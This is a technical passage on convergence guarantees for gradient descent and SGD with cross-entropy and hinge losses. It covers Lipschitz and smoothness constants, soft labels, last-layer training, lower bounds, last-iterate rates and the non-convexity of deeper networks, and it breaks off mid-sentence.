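Published values of this constant have differed. Since the gradient of cross-entropy is softmax minus a fixed vector, β is also the Lipschitz constant of the softmax function. Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, lists nine works that take it to be 1 and one that reports ¼. Toure and Stephens also place the eigenvalues of H between 0 and ¼. With probabilities (½, ½) the eigenvalues are 0 and ½, so ¼ is too small. It is the right value for the logistic loss as a function of the single number u. Changing from u to the logits multiplies the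 second derivative by √2 twice, which doubles ¼ to ½.

Nair proves that softmax is ½-Lipschitz in every ℓr norm with r ≥ 1, using the same norm for the logits and the probabilities. For the ℓ1 norm, the constant is the largest sum of absolute entries in any column of H. For column k, this sum is 2p_k(1 − p_k), which is at most ½. H is symmetric, so its rows have the same sums, and the bound for the ℓ∞ norm is also ½. An interpolation inequality for matrix norms then extends the bound to every ℓr norm in between.

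The bound of ½ cannot be improved. In the L1 and L∞ norms, softmax reaches it whenever one class has probability ½, for instance at the logits (log(K − 1), 0, …, 0). In the norms between them, softmax with three or more classes only approaches the bound, because reaching it would require the probabilities (½, ½, 0, …, 0) and softmax never outputs an exact zero. Nair's numerical example has ten logits, two at 0 and eight at −20, and gives a ratio of about 0.49999995. The survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) also reports ½, with its own proof and a numerical check.

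"Every norm" needs care in a convergence proof because smoothness in a given norm measures the change in the gradient in the dual norm, whereas Nair uses the same norm on both sides of the inequality. The two definitions agree only for L2. Under the dual-norm definition, the entries of d in the L∞ case can range from −1 to 1, an interval of width 2, so the variance can reach 1 and β = 1. In the L1 case the width is at most 1, so β = ¼.

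A standard step size for gradient descent on a β-smooth function is 1/β, so using β = ½ in place of β = 1 doubles the step that a proof allows. Pu and colleagues compare softmax with sparsemax, an alternative that can give classes a probability of exactly zero and whose loss has β = 1. In their experiments on recommendation data, the best learning rates for softmax were higher than those for the sparse alternatives. This agrees with the constants but is weak evidence for them, because Pu and colleagues tried only three learning rates, and a learning rate acts on the weights while β describes curvature in the logits.

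### Soft labels, averages and class weights

Training targets are often mixtures of classes. A soft label is a list of probabilities q = (q₁, …, q_K), and its loss is the weighted average of the per-label losses:

ℓ(z, q) = q₁·ℓ(z, 1) + … + q_K·ℓ(z, K)

A weighted average of convex functions is convex, and a weighted average of L-Lipschitz functions is L-Lipschitz. Any loss that satisfies the per-label assumption therefore satisfies it for all soft labels too, with the same L. For cross-entropy, the gradient becomes p − q and the Hessian does not change.

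Label smoothing is the most common case. It usually spreads the smoothing weight uniformly over all K classes, as *Label Smoothing is a Pragmatic Information Bottleneck* (2025) describes. With a smoothing weight of 0.1 and three classes, the correct class gets a target of 0.933 and each of the others gets 0.033. For the logits (2, 1, 0) with the third class correct, smoothing lowers the loss from 2.41 to 2.31. It also lowers the loss's Lipschitz constant in the L2 norm from 1.414 to 1.344.

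Smoothing also gives the loss a minimum, which cross-entropy with a hard label lacks. The gradient p − q vanishes at finite logits, namely z_k = log q_k. The lowest loss is then the entropy of q, 0.291 in this example, so a guarantee for smoothed training should not aim at zero. *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization* (2026) explains the effect for two classes. If the targets are 1 − ε and ε, and t is the logit difference in favour of the correct class, the smoothed loss is

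(1 − 2ε)·log(1 + exp(−t)) + ε·log(2 + 2·cosh t).

The last term is convex and grows in both directions, so it penalises large logit differences whichever class they favour.

The same rules cover less familiar losses, such as the one *PLD* (2025) proposes for knowledge distillation, in which a small network learns from the outputs of a larger one. This loss ranks the classes and, at each position in the ranking, applies a weighted cross-entropy to the classes not yet placed. *PLD* proves that the loss is convex by the sum rule, because the weights are non-negative. If the weights also sum to 1, the rules give L ≤ √2 and β ≤ ½ for all logits, though *PLD* claims a Lipschitz gradient only on bounded domains.

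The general rule can fail when weights are negative. For example, with two classes, 1.1 times the hinge loss for the correct label minus 0.1 times the hinge loss for the other label is not convex, because its slope falls from −1.1 to −1.2 as the margin t increases past −1. With cross-entropy, the combination stays convex as long as the weights have a non-negative sum, because all the per-label losses share one Hessian. Its Lipschitz constant still grows, from 1.41 to 1.56 for weights of 1.1 and −0.1.

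Averaging over examples or tokens also preserves both properties. If every output moves by at most δ, the average loss changes by at most Lδ. The constant changes when a proof treats all the outputs as one long vector. For a passage of 1,000 tokens with cross-entropy at each position, the average loss has an L2 Lipschitz constant of √2/√1,000 ≈ 0.045 with respect to that vector, while the sum of the losses has a constant of √2·√1,000 ≈ 44.7. The constants in two papers on language models may therefore differ by a factor of 1,000 only because one paper averages the losses and the other adds them.

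With class weights, the largest weight again sets the single constant, so cross-entropy has L equal to √2 times that weight and β equal to half that weight. This can be pessimistic when the heavy classes are rare. Suppose 10% of the examples have weight 9 and the rest have weight 1. Then L = 9√2, and its square contains a factor of 81, while the average squared weight is only 9. A proof for SGD that uses the average squared length of the gradient therefore gives the same guarantee with a ninth as many steps.

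### Multiclass hinge losses

The hinge loss has several extensions to many classes, and their constants differ widely. Crammer and Singer's version penalises only the strongest wrong class:

ℓ(z, y) = max(0, 1 + max_{k≠y} z_k − z_y)

The multiclass hinge loss, max(0, 1 + max_{j≠y} z_j − z_y) for logits z and correct class y, is the largest of several linear functions, so it is convex. Where it is positive, its gradient has a 1 at the strongest wrong class, a −1 at the correct class and zeros elsewhere. Its Lipschitz constants are the same as those of cross-entropy, but the size of its gradient reaches them, while that of cross-entropy only approaches them. For the logits (2, 1, 0) with the third class correct, the loss is 3 and the gradient is (1, 0, −1), with length √2.

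Weston and Watkins's version sums the hinge losses over all the wrong classes. It is convex by the sum rule, but its gradient can be large. When every term is positive, the gradient has K − 1 entries equal to 1 and an entry of −(K − 1) at the correct class, so its length is √(K(K − 1)), or 999.5 for 1,000 classes. In the three-class example, the loss is 5 and the gradient is (1, 1, −2). Dividing the loss by K − 1 brings the Lipschitz constant back to at most √2.

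Most of that steepness comes from the logit of the correct class. *Data-dependent Generalization Bounds for Multi-class Classification* therefore splits the Lipschitz condition into two constants, one for the whole logit vector and one for the correct class's logit. For the Weston–Watkins loss these are of order √K and K, and the larger one applies to only one coordinate.

The table lists the constants for K logits. The class weights are at most c, and the squared-error row assumes that the Euclidean length of z − y is at most B.

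| Loss | L in L1 | L in L2 | L in L∞ | β in L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, hard or soft labels | 1 | √2 | 2 | ½ |
| Cross-entropy with class weights | c | √2·c | 2c | c/2 |
| Crammer–Singer hinge | 1 | √2 | 2 | none |
| Weston–Watkins hinge | K − 1 | √(K(K − 1)) | 2(K − 1) | none |
| Half squared error | B | B | √K·B | 1 |

For soft labels and class weights, the entries are upper limits that hold for every choice of label.

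### Cross-entropy and squared loss under the 2018 assumption

Allen-Zhu and colleagues write that their assumption includes cross-entropy and, for bounded labels, squared loss. Neither claim is literally true, but the first is easy to fix.

Cross-entropy is non-negative, convex and ½-smooth, but its L2 constant is √2, not 1. With three or more classes, it also fails the condition on ℓ(0, y), because when all logits are zero, every class has probability 1/K and the loss is log K, which exceeds 1. Dividing the loss by the larger of √2 and log K fixes both problems. The divisor is √2 for up to four classes and 6.9 for 1,000.

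Dividing the loss this way does not change which weights are best, but an error of ε in the rescaled loss is an error of 6.9ε in the original one. The number of steps in their two-layer theorem grows as 1/ε², so reaching an error of ε in the original loss takes about 48 times as many steps. The required network width grows as well.

Squared loss has a more serious problem because, as with one output, it is Lipschitz only where the residuals are bounded, and bounded labels alone do not ensure that. With many outputs, the bound applies to the length of the whole residual vector. If each of 100 outputs can be off by up to 1, the Lipschitz constant L is 10.

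The regression experiment in the same paper illustrates the theory but is even further from meeting the assumption. On inputs of length 1, the target function reaches about 25 in absolute value, so half the squared error at zero output can reach about 312, while the assumption allows at most 1.

The Huber loss removes the need for bounded outputs here too. The Huber loss with threshold 1, applied to the length of z − y, is non-negative, convex, 1-Lipschitz and 1-smooth. For labels of length at most 1, its value at zero output is at most ½.

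## Proving convergence when the objective is convex in the weights

In a linear classifier, a loss that is convex and Lipschitz in the output makes the training objective convex and Lipschitz in the weights, so the classical convergence proof applies. The same holds for a deep network if training changes only its last layer, a common way to adapt a pretrained network to a new task.

### Training only the last layer

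If the lower layers stay frozen, they map each input x to a fixed feature vector φ(x), and the last layer computes the logits z = Wφ(x), where W has one row per class. Every logit is linear in W, so F is convex for any loss that passes the per-label check.

As in any linear model with cross-entropy, the gradient on one example has the length of p − e_y, at most √2, times the length of the input, which here is φ(x). If b is the length of the longest feature vector in the training set, then

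G ≤ √2·b.

This product is exact and its first factor can come arbitrarily close to √2, so no general argument can lower the bound. *Clipping the Price of Adaptivity at the Tail* shows that the first factor equals √(1 − 1/K) at W = 0. With 1,000 classes and features of length 1, the first gradient on an example from that starting point therefore has length 0.9995, compared with the bound of 1.414.

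The average over a training set can be less steep, because gradients from different examples partly cancel. If a two-class data set contains the same feature vector equally often with each label, the gradient of F is never longer than b/√2. But SGD uses one example at a time, so its proof still needs a bound on the individual gradients.

A bias term in the last layer acts like an extra feature that always equals 1. It raises the largest feature length from b to √(b² + 1), so when b = 1, the bound on G rises from √2 to 2.

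Rescaling all the features by the same factor does not improve the guarantee, even though longer features increase G. If every feature doubles, G doubles, but weights half as large give the same outputs. Starting from W = 0, this halves the distance R to the comparison weights, so the product RG stays the same. Only the correct step size changes, shrinking by a factor of four.

### The basic theorem, line by line

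Let F be convex, let U be any weights at distance at most R from the starting weights W₀, and let G be at least as large as every gradient that training meets. After T steps of gradient descent with step size η = R/(G√T), the average iterate W̄ = (W₀ + … + W_{T−1})/T satisfies

F(W̄) ≤ F(U) + RG/√T.

The proof follows the squared distance to U. Write g_t for the gradient, or any subgradient, at W_t. Since W_{t+1} = W_t − ηg_t, expanding the square gives

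(1) ‖W_{t+1} − U‖² = ‖W_t − U‖² − 2η⟨g_t, W_t − U⟩ + η²‖g_t‖².

This is pure algebra and holds for any function. **Convexity** enters in the next line, the subgradient inequality applied at W_t and U:

(2) ⟨g_t, W_t − U⟩ ≥ F(W_t) − F(U).

If W_t is worse than U, the step therefore has a component that points towards U. The **Lipschitz bound** limits how much the last term in (1) can spoil this:

(3) ‖g_t‖² ≤ G².

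Putting (2) and (3) into (1) and rearranging gives

(4) 2η(F(W_t) − F(U)) ≤ ‖W_t − U‖² − ‖W_{t+1} − U‖² + η²G².

Summing over t = 0, …, T − 1 cancels all the distances except the first and the last. The first is at most R², and dropping the last only weakens the inequality. Dividing by 2ηT leaves

(5) average of F(W_t) − F(U) ≤ R²/(2ηT) + ηG²/2.

A small η makes the first term large because training moves too slowly, and a large η makes the second term large because the steps overshoot. The two terms are equal at η = R/(G√T), where each is RG/(2√T).

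The proof uses convexity again to bound the loss of the average weights, since F(W̄) is at most the average of the losses F(W_t). The best iterate satisfies the same bound without this use of convexity, because its loss is also at most that average.

Bubeck's *Convex Optimization* (2015) proves the theorem for a version of the algorithm that projects the weights back into a bounded region after every step. Projecting onto a convex region that contains U cannot increase the distance to U, so the same proof works.

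Line (2) involves only the weights that training visits and only the direction towards U, so F need not be convex elsewhere. If the step size is fixed, line (5) holds for every U at once, although the bound is weaker when U is farther away.

### What the numbers come to

If the features have length 1, so that G = √2, and the comparison weights are at distance R = 10, the theorem guarantees an error of at most 0.1 after T = R²G²/ε² = 100 · 2/0.01 = 20,000 steps with step size 10/(√2 · √20,000) = 0.05.

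For example, suppose a unit vector v separates two classes with margin 0.3, so ⟨v, φ(x)⟩ is at least 0.3 for one class and at most −0.3 for the other. Let U have the rows 7.07v and −7.07v, which gives it length 10. The correct logit then exceeds the other by at least 4.24 on every example, so F(U) is at most 0.014. Training from zero weights starts at a loss of log 2 ≈ 0.693, and the theorem guarantees a loss of at most 0.114 after 20,000 steps.

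SGD satisfies the same bound on average. The example drawn at step t does not depend on W_t, so g_t is on average a subgradient of F and line (2) holds on average. Line (3) also holds on average if the average of ‖g_t‖² is at most G². On a data set of 50,000 examples, the 20,000 steps require a billion single-example gradients with full gradient descent and 20,000 with SGD.

A bound on the error averaged over random choices still allows a large error in a single run. A bound that holds with probability 1 − δ must be larger by a factor of order √log(1/δ). Carmon and Hinder (2024) show this with matching upper and lower bounds in *The Price of Adaptivity in Stochastic Convex Optimization*. For δ = 0.01, the factor is about 2.1, ignoring constants.

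### What smoothness adds

The basic theorem uses only the steepness of cross-entropy, but the loss is also ½-smooth in the logits. Changing W by D changes the logits by Dφ(x), whose length is at most b times that of D, so F is β-smooth in the weights with β = ½b². For a β-smooth function, a gradient step of size 1/β is certain to reduce the objective:

F(W_{t+1}) ≤ F(W_t) − ‖∇F(W_t)‖²/(2β).

Adding this to the subgradient inequality (2) gives

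F(W_{t+1}) − F(U) ≤ ⟨∇F(W_t), W_t − U⟩ − ‖∇F(W_t)‖²/(2β).

By line (1) with η = 1/β, the right-hand side equals (β/2)(‖W_t − U‖² − ‖W_{t+1} − U‖²). The term η²‖g_t‖², which the basic proof could only bound by η²G², is gone because the guaranteed decrease pays for it. Summing cancels the distances as before. The objective never rises from step to step, so the last iterate is the best one, and

F(W_T) − F(U) ≤ βR²/(2T).

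With β = ½ and R = 10, the right-hand side is 25/T, so 250 steps are enough for an error of 0.1. The step size is 2, which is 40 times the previous one. Bubeck states a theorem of the same form with a constant four times as large, which would give about 1,000 steps. He attributes the speed-up to "auto-tuning", meaning that the gradients of a smooth function shrink near a minimum, so the steps shrink too.

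The gap between the two rates widens as the target error gets smaller. The smooth bound guarantees an error of 0.01 after 2,500 steps, while the basic theorem needs two million. Nesterov's accelerated gradient descent, which also uses information from earlier steps, improves the rate for smooth convex functions from 1/T to 1/T².

These results assume exact gradients. On 50,000 examples, 250 full-gradient steps require 12.5 million single-example gradients, 625 times as many as SGD needs under the basic theorem. For an error of 0.1, full gradient descent needs fewer single-example gradients than SGD only on data sets with fewer than 80 examples.

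SGD itself gains much less from smoothness because its noise generally does not vanish near a minimum. *Last-Iterate Complexity of SGD for Convex and Smooth Stochastic Problems* (Garrigos, Cortild and colleagues, 2025) measures this noise by σ², the variance of the single-example gradients at a minimiser. The error of SGD shrinks at close to 1/T if σ² is zero, which happens exactly when one weight vector minimises the loss on every example. Otherwise, the rate goes back to about 1/√T.

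Garrigos and colleagues call the class of convex functions that are both Lipschitz and smooth "quite narrow", but it includes the cross-entropy objective for last-layer training. Their theorem assumes that a minimiser exists. With hard labels, no minimiser exists if some W classifies every example correctly. Label smoothing restores one.

### No method does better on the whole class

Could a cleverer analysis improve RG/√T without smoothness? A simple function shows that it could not. Let there be at least T weights, and let

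F(w) = G · max(w₁, …, w_T).

This function is convex and G-Lipschitz. If training starts at w = 0 and, whenever several coordinates tie for the maximum, uses G times the unit vector of the first one as the subgradient, then the first step changes only w₁, the second only w₂, and so on. The coordinate w_T is still 0 in each of the first T iterates, so the maximum is at least 0 for each of them and for their average. The comparison weights U, with every coordinate equal to −R/√T, lie at distance R from the start and have F(U) = −RG/√T. The error is therefore at least RG/√T, which equals the upper bound.

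The argument holds for any step size and covers every method that starts at zero and moves only in combinations of past subgradients, including momentum. Bubeck adds a quadratic term to obtain a function with a minimiser, and proves a lower bound of RG/(2(1 + √T)) on the error of the best iterate. With R = 10 and G = √2, no method of this kind can guarantee an error of 0.1 in fewer than about 4,860 steps.

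Both constructions need at least as many weights as steps. When there are fewer weights than steps, other methods have errors that shrink exponentially, but each of their steps takes a lot of computation in high dimension. A last layer with 768 features and 1,000 classes has 768,000 weights, so the restriction does not help there.

The lower bound is for the worst function in the class, so a particular loss may need fewer steps. The function above has kinks that smooth losses lack, so the bound is consistent with the 250 steps for cross-entropy. Hinge losses have kinks, and for them the basic theorem's figure of 20,000 steps still applies.

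### Dropping one assumption

Without the Lipschitz bound, line (3) fails and training can diverge even when the objective is convex. For example, half the squared error with one weight, one feature equal to 7.07 and the label 0 gives F(w) = 25w². With the step size of 0.05 used above, each step multiplies w by −1.5. Starting at w = 1, the weight reaches about 3,325 after 20 steps.

This matters for last-layer training because practitioners often add weight decay, a penalty (λ/2)‖W‖² on large weights. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Revisiting Subgradient Method* that most convex learning problems with such a penalty are not Lipschitz. They divide each step by the length of the subgradient, so that every step has length c/√(T + 1) for a chosen constant c. The iterates then stay in a ball around the minimiser with squared radius R² + c², and a convex function is Lipschitz on a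 bounded region. With c = R, the error is at most R/√(T + 1) times the Lipschitz constant on that ball.

The local constant can be large. For F(w) = 25w² and R = 1, it is 70.7, so the guarantee requires 500,000 steps for an error of 0.1. Plain gradient descent with step size 1/β = 0.02 reaches the minimum in one step.

With weight decay, the gradient can also be bounded more directly. If training starts from W = 0 with ηλ ≤ 1, each step multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ and then adds a vector of length at most ηG, so the length of the weights never exceeds G/λ. The penalty's gradient is then at most G, and the total gradient at most 2G. The basic theorem applies with 2G in place of G, but it requires four times as many steps, or 80,000 in the running example.

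The penalty also makes the objective strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards by at least λ in every direction. For a λ-strongly convex objective, Bubeck proves an error of at most 2G²/(λ(T + 1)), using decreasing steps and an average that gives later iterates more weight. With 2G as the gradient bound and λ = 0.001, guaranteeing an error of 0.1 takes 160,000 steps, twice as many as the general theorem requires. Guaranteeing an error of 0.01 takes 1.6 million steps, compared with eight million under the general theorem.

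Without convexity, line (2) can fail, and training can stop at a local minimum with a high loss. Consider a linear model with one weight and the sigmoid loss, which is Lipschitz and smooth. Nine examples have the feature value 1 and the label +1, and one outlier has the feature value 20 and the label −1. Gradient descent from w = −1 with step size 0.1 settles at w ≈ −0.096, where the average loss is 0.484, compared with 0.100 at w = 10. The slope at the stopping point is zero, so further steps don't reduce the loss. The left side of (2) is therefore zero, but its right side is 0.384.

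A weaker guarantee holds if F is weakly convex, meaning that adding a large enough quadratic (ρ/2)‖W‖² makes it convex. Li, Zhao and colleagues show that normalised steps then bring the gradient of a smoothed version of F below ε in on the order of 1/ε⁴ steps, if the set of weights with loss below any given value is bounded. A similar result was already known for Lipschitz objectives. These results guarantee only a nearly flat point, which could be one like the flat point at w ≈ −0.096 above.

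### The last iterate

Practitioners usually keep the final weights, but the basic theorem applies to the average of the weights over all steps. These can differ. For example, if gradient descent on F(w) = |w| with a fixed step size η = 0.05 reaches w = 0.02, it then alternates between −0.03 and 0.02. The average of these two positions is −0.005, which is closer to the minimum at 0 than either.

With enough dimensions, the last iterate can have a larger error than this. When the step sizes decrease in proportion to 1/√t, as is usual, its worst-case error is of order log(T)/√T. Jain and colleagues showed in 2019 that unusual step sizes remove the logarithm, but these depend on T. They conjectured that no schedule chosen without knowing T in advance could do the same.

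Kornowski and Shamir (2026) proved the conjecture in *Gradient Descent's Last Iterate is Often (slightly) Suboptimal*. If the step-size schedule is fixed in advance and does not depend on T, the best possible guarantee for the last iterate is of order √(log(T)/T), even without noise in the gradients.

The proof first shows that most steps must be close to 1/√t. Suppose the weights reach a minimum with a kink just before the final step, and the subgradient there has length 1. The final step then moves them away from the minimum by its full length, so the last error can be as large as the last step. No step may therefore be much larger than 1/√t. The steps must also add up to about √T, or training cannot get down a gentle quadratic slope in time. For steps that meet both conditions, Kornowski and Shamir build a function in many dimensions, a maximum of linear functions like the one above, on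 which the last iterate's error has the extra factor.

They also give a schedule that attains the rate, including for SGD:

η_t = D/(G√((t + 1)(1 + log(t + 1)))),

where D is the diameter of the region that the weights must stay in. The expected error after t steps is at most 3DG√((1 + log(t + 1))/(t + 1)). If the region is a ball of radius 10 around the starting point, then D = 20, and an error of 0.1 takes about 12.5 million steps. The logarithm accounts for a factor of 17 over the 20,000 steps of the basic theorem. The remaining factor of 36 comes from the constant 3 and from using the diameter instead of the radius, so it may reflect the proof more than the method.

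Fixing the number of steps in advance avoids the logarithmic factor in the convergence rate. Running schedules of length 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on back to back gives the optimal rate at the end of each run, but not partway through a run.

Full gradient descent on a smooth objective avoids this problem because the objective falls at every step. For SGD on smooth convex losses, Garrigos and colleagues prove an error bound of order log(T)/√T for the last iterate, without assuming that the gradient noise is bounded everywhere. When they wrote, it was not known whether the logarithm is necessary.

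These results bound the expected error at a given step, but the error along a single run can take much longer to fall and stay low. Ou, Paudice and Wang (2026) show this in *Nearly Tight Almost Sure Convergence Rates for the Last iterate of SGD*. If the noise is assumed only to have a bounded average square, the last iterate's error along a run falls as about k^(−1/4) for general convex objectives, where k is the step number. For smooth objectives whose gradient vanishes at a minimiser, the rate is about k^(−1/3). Neither exponent can be improved for the last iterate, but suitable averages of the iterates reach nearly k^(−1/2).

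The cause is rare, large gradient noise late in training, whose effect is diluted by averaging the iterates but not by using only the last one. In last-layer training with cross-entropy, gradient norms are at most √2·b, so the noise is bounded. Ou and colleagues note that known bounds for such well-behaved noise extend to single runs with only extra logarithmic factors.

### Not knowing R and G

The step size R/(G√T) depends on R and G, which the user may not know. By line (5), a step size that is too large or too small by a factor of c multiplies the error bound by (c + 1/c)/2. For c = 10 this is about 5, and restoring the original bound takes about 25 times as many steps.

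Better methods adjust themselves without knowing R and G, and Carmon and Hinder study how much this must weaken their guarantees. They define a method's price of adaptivity as the largest factor, over a stated range of R and G, by which its guaranteed error exceeds the best possible error when R and G are known.

If G is known and R is uncertain by a factor ρ, the expected error grows by a factor of order √log ρ compared with knowing both, and no method can avoid this. For ρ = 1,000,000 the factor is about 3.7, apart from constants. If R is known and G is not, the error grows by only a constant factor, because adaptive versions of SGD set the step size from observed gradients. If R is uncertain by a factor ρ and G by a factor ℓ, the error grows by a factor at least of order min(ρ, ℓ)/√T, which is about 7 when ρ and ℓ are both 1,000 and T is 20,000 steps. When only the average squared gradient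 is bounded, this lower bound rises to order min(ρ, ℓ), up to a maximum of order √T. The same example reaches the maximum, which is about 141, apart from constants.

The proof compares two problems that differ only in a rare example. In the first, every example gives the loss α|w − ρ|, whose minimum is at w = ρ. In the second, about one example in T instead gives a very steep loss centred at 0, which moves the minimum of the average loss to 0. With constant probability, the rare example never appears in T draws. A method then receives the same data in both problems, so it must do badly on at least one of them.

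Last-layer training avoids most of this difficulty. The training set is finite and the features do not change, so one pass over the data finds b and therefore a valid G. Only R remains unknown, which adds a logarithmic overhead. Even this overhead nearly disappears with full gradients on a smooth objective, where Carmon and Hinder point out that line search, which tries several step sizes at each step, adds almost no computation.

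The difficulty returns if the goal is low expected loss on new data, which may include an input with a much longer feature vector than any in the training set. Scaling every feature vector to length 1 removes the problem. For the general case, *Clipping the Price of Adaptivity at the Tail* limits how far a prediction may move from the prediction of the starting weights. Its method trains with a grid of step sizes, then uses fresh examples to choose one of the resulting weight vectors and the size of the limit. The limit bounds how much a rare extreme input can raise the loss, and the price of adaptivity falls to logarithmic factors in both uncertainties. Carmon and Hinder's lower bound does not apply to this method because the bound treats the objective as a single function of the weights, with no separate output to limit.

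## Why training hidden layers breaks the proof

The convergence proof for last-layer training requires the objective, as a function of the weights, to satisfy the subgradient inequality and have a gradient bounded by G. Once training changes a hidden layer, both conditions can fail, even for a network with two weights and a loss that is convex and Lipschitz in the output for every label.

### Two good networks with a bad midpoint

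Take a network with the input x = 1, one hidden unit without an activation function, and output z = w₁·w₂. With logistic loss and the label +1, the objective is

F(w₁, w₂) = log(1 + exp(−w₁w₂)).

At both (2, 2) and (−2, −2), the output is 4 and the loss is 0.018. At their midpoint, (0, 0), the output is 0 and the loss is 0.693, but convexity would allow a loss of at most 0.018 there.

The gradient of F is −(1 − p)·(w₂, w₁), where p is the predicted probability of the correct label. The gradient is zero at (0, 0), so gradient descent that starts there never moves. At that point, the subgradient inequality with U = (2, 2) would require 0 ≥ 0.693 − 0.018, which is false.

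Wider networks have the same problem. In a network with one hidden layer, reordering the hidden units along with their weights leaves the output unchanged. If F were convex, averaging the weights over all orderings could not raise the loss. But averaging makes all the hidden units identical, so the averaged network computes something that a single hidden unit could compute. So if a wide network fits the data better than any one-unit network, its objective is not convex.

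### Splitting the curvature

For one example and one output, the chain rule splits the Hessian of the objective into two terms:

∇²F = ℓ″(z)·∇f ∇fᵀ + ℓ′(z)·∇²f

Here ∇f and ∇²f are the gradient and Hessian of the network's output with respect to the weights. With K logits, the ℓ″ term becomes JᵀHJ, where H is the Hessian of the loss with respect to the logits and J is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights. The ℓ′ term becomes a sum over the logits.

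The term with ℓ″ is the Gauss–Newton term. Its curvature in a direction d is ℓ″(z)·⟨∇f, d⟩², which is never negative if the loss is convex in the output. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) proves the general version for every network f, and notes that for a linear model the Gauss–Newton term is the whole Hessian. With a convex loss, any negative curvature must therefore come from the term with ℓ′, which *Convergence Analysis of Newton's Method for Neural Networks in the Overparameterized Limit* (2026) calls the "non-convex contribution". The Lipschitz assumption gives |ℓ′| ≤ L, so the eigenvalues of this term are at most L times the largest absolute eigenvalue of ∇²f, the curvature of the network, in absolute value.

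For the two-weight network, ∇f = (w₂, w₁), and ∇²f has eigenvalues 1 and −1 everywhere. At (0, 0), ∇f is zero, so the Gauss–Newton term vanishes. The slope ℓ′ is −½ there, so the Hessian of the loss has eigenvalues −½ and ½. The table compares this point with two others.

| Weights | Loss | Direction | Gauss–Newton term | Non-convex contribution | Total curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.693 | (1, 1) | 0 | −0.500 | −0.500 |
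| (0, 0) | 0.693 | (1, −1) | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| (2, 2) | 0.018 | (1, 1) | 0.141 | −0.018 | 0.123 |
| (2, 2) | 0.018 | (1, −1) | 0 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| (2, −2) | 4.018 | (1, 1) | 0 | −0.982 | −0.982 |
| (2, −2) | 4.018 | (1, −1) | 0.141 | 0.982 | 1.123 |

The negative curvature comes close to its limit of L = 1 where the prediction is badly wrong, and nearly disappears where the prediction is good because the slope of the loss is small there. In this example the objective curves upwards in every direction exactly where w₁w₂ is above about 0.74. The positive weights that meet this condition form a convex set, so the basic proof covers any run that stays inside the set and is compared with a U that is also in it. *A New Perspective on Shampoo's Preconditioner* (2024) cites measurements in which the Gauss–Newton term closely tracks the full Hessian while real networks train.

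Together, the two assumptions give a weaker form of the subgradient inequality. If L times the network's curvature never exceeds ρ, then F is ρ-weakly convex, and

⟨∇F(W), W − U⟩ ≥ F(W) − F(U) − (ρ/2)·‖W − U‖².

The two-weight network has ρ = 1. For W = (0, 0) and U = (2, 2), the extra term is 4 and the gap in loss is 0.675, so the inequality gives no useful bound. It becomes useful if ρ times the squared distance to U is small compared with the gap in loss. That can happen in very wide networks, because their curvature near a random start shrinks roughly as 1/√m, where m is the width. *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proves this for smooth activations.

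With a third weight there is no longer even a constant ρ, because the curvature of the network z = w₁w₂w₃ grows with the weights. At (−5, −5, −5), the Hessian of the objective has an eigenvalue of −5, and weights of larger magnitude make it more negative.

A loss can also be non-convex even if its Hessian has no negative curvature wherever it exists. Take the logistic loss with output z = max(0, u), one weight u and the label +1. The network is piecewise linear, so the non-convex contribution to the Hessian is zero wherever the Hessian exists, and the curvature is never negative there. But the loss is 0.693 for all negative u and falls once u is positive, so its graph bends downwards at the kink. Since the loss is 0.693 at u = −2 and 0.127 at u = 2, convexity would allow at most 0.410 at the midpoint, u = 0, where the loss is 0.693. A proof for ReLU networks, whose hidden units compute max(0,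 ·), therefore has to treat the kinks separately.

### How the Lipschitz constant grows through the layers

The gradient in the weights is Jᵀ times the gradient in the logits, so its length is at most L times the network's sensitivity to its weights. This is an instance of the rule, proved in the survey by Luo and colleagues, that the Lipschitz constant of a composition is at most the product of the constants of its parts. For a linear model, the sensitivity is the length of the input, which is fixed. For the two-weight network, it is √(w₁² + w₂²), which grows with the weights. Although L = 1 throughout, the gradient of F has length 5 at (0, 10) and 500 at (0, 1000), so no single G bounds it for all weights.

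In a deeper network with weight matrices W₁, …, W_D, suppose that the activation function is 1-Lipschitz and maps 0 to 0, as ReLU and tanh do. Let ‖W_j‖ be the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. The signal that reaches layer k then has length at most ‖x‖ times the norms of the earlier layers. A change in the output of layer k grows by at most the product of the norms of the later layers on its way to z. The gradient with respect to W_k therefore has length at most

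L · ‖x‖ · (product of ‖W_j‖ over all layers j ≠ k).

For ten layers whose weight matrices all have norm s, with L = 1 and an input of length 1, the bound on the whole gradient is √10·s⁹. This is 3.2 for s = 1, 122 for s = 1.5 and 1,619 for s = 2. A network of ten scalar weights without activation functions can come arbitrarily close to this bound if the loss reaches its steepest slope. Raising s from 1 to 1.5 would multiply the step count R²G²/ε² by about 1,500, because it grows with the square of G.

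*Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) uses a similar product, of all the spectral norms, to bound how much the output changes when the input changes. This bound includes every layer and applies to fixed weights, so it can't replace G.

Limiting the weights can restore a finite G. *DP-SGD with weight clipping* (2023) does this for differentially private training, which must limit the influence of any one example. It caps the norm of each layer's weights and computes a gradient bound from the caps. For the two-weight network, keeping the weights within distance B of zero gives G ≤ L·B. This restores the Lipschitz condition but does not make the loss convex.

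Smoothness fails in the same way. At (0, t), the Hessian of the two-weight objective has an entry t²/4, which is 25 at t = 10 and grows without bound as t increases, even though the logistic loss is ¼-smooth in the network's output.

### Convergence to a point with a small gradient

Without convexity, most theorems guarantee only that the gradient becomes small. Mu and Klabjan prove this for single-output feedforward networks of any width and depth, from any starting weights and on any data set. The loss only has to be non-negative and smooth in the output. The activation functions must be Lipschitz and smooth, which allows tanh, sigmoid and GELU (a smooth relative of ReLU) but not ReLU.

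Their proof replaces the constant β with a quantity that depends on the weights. Between two weight vectors W and W′, the gradient changes by at most ‖W − W′‖ times a polynomial of degree 2D − 2 in ‖W‖ and ‖W′‖, times a factor 1 + √F(W). With two layers the degree is 2, which matches the t²/4 above. The step size then adapts to the current weights:

η_t = 1 / [C · (1 + √F(W_t)) · (1 + ‖W_t‖ + … + ‖W_t‖^(2D−2))],

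where C depends on the architecture, the data and the loss. The rest of the argument has three steps:

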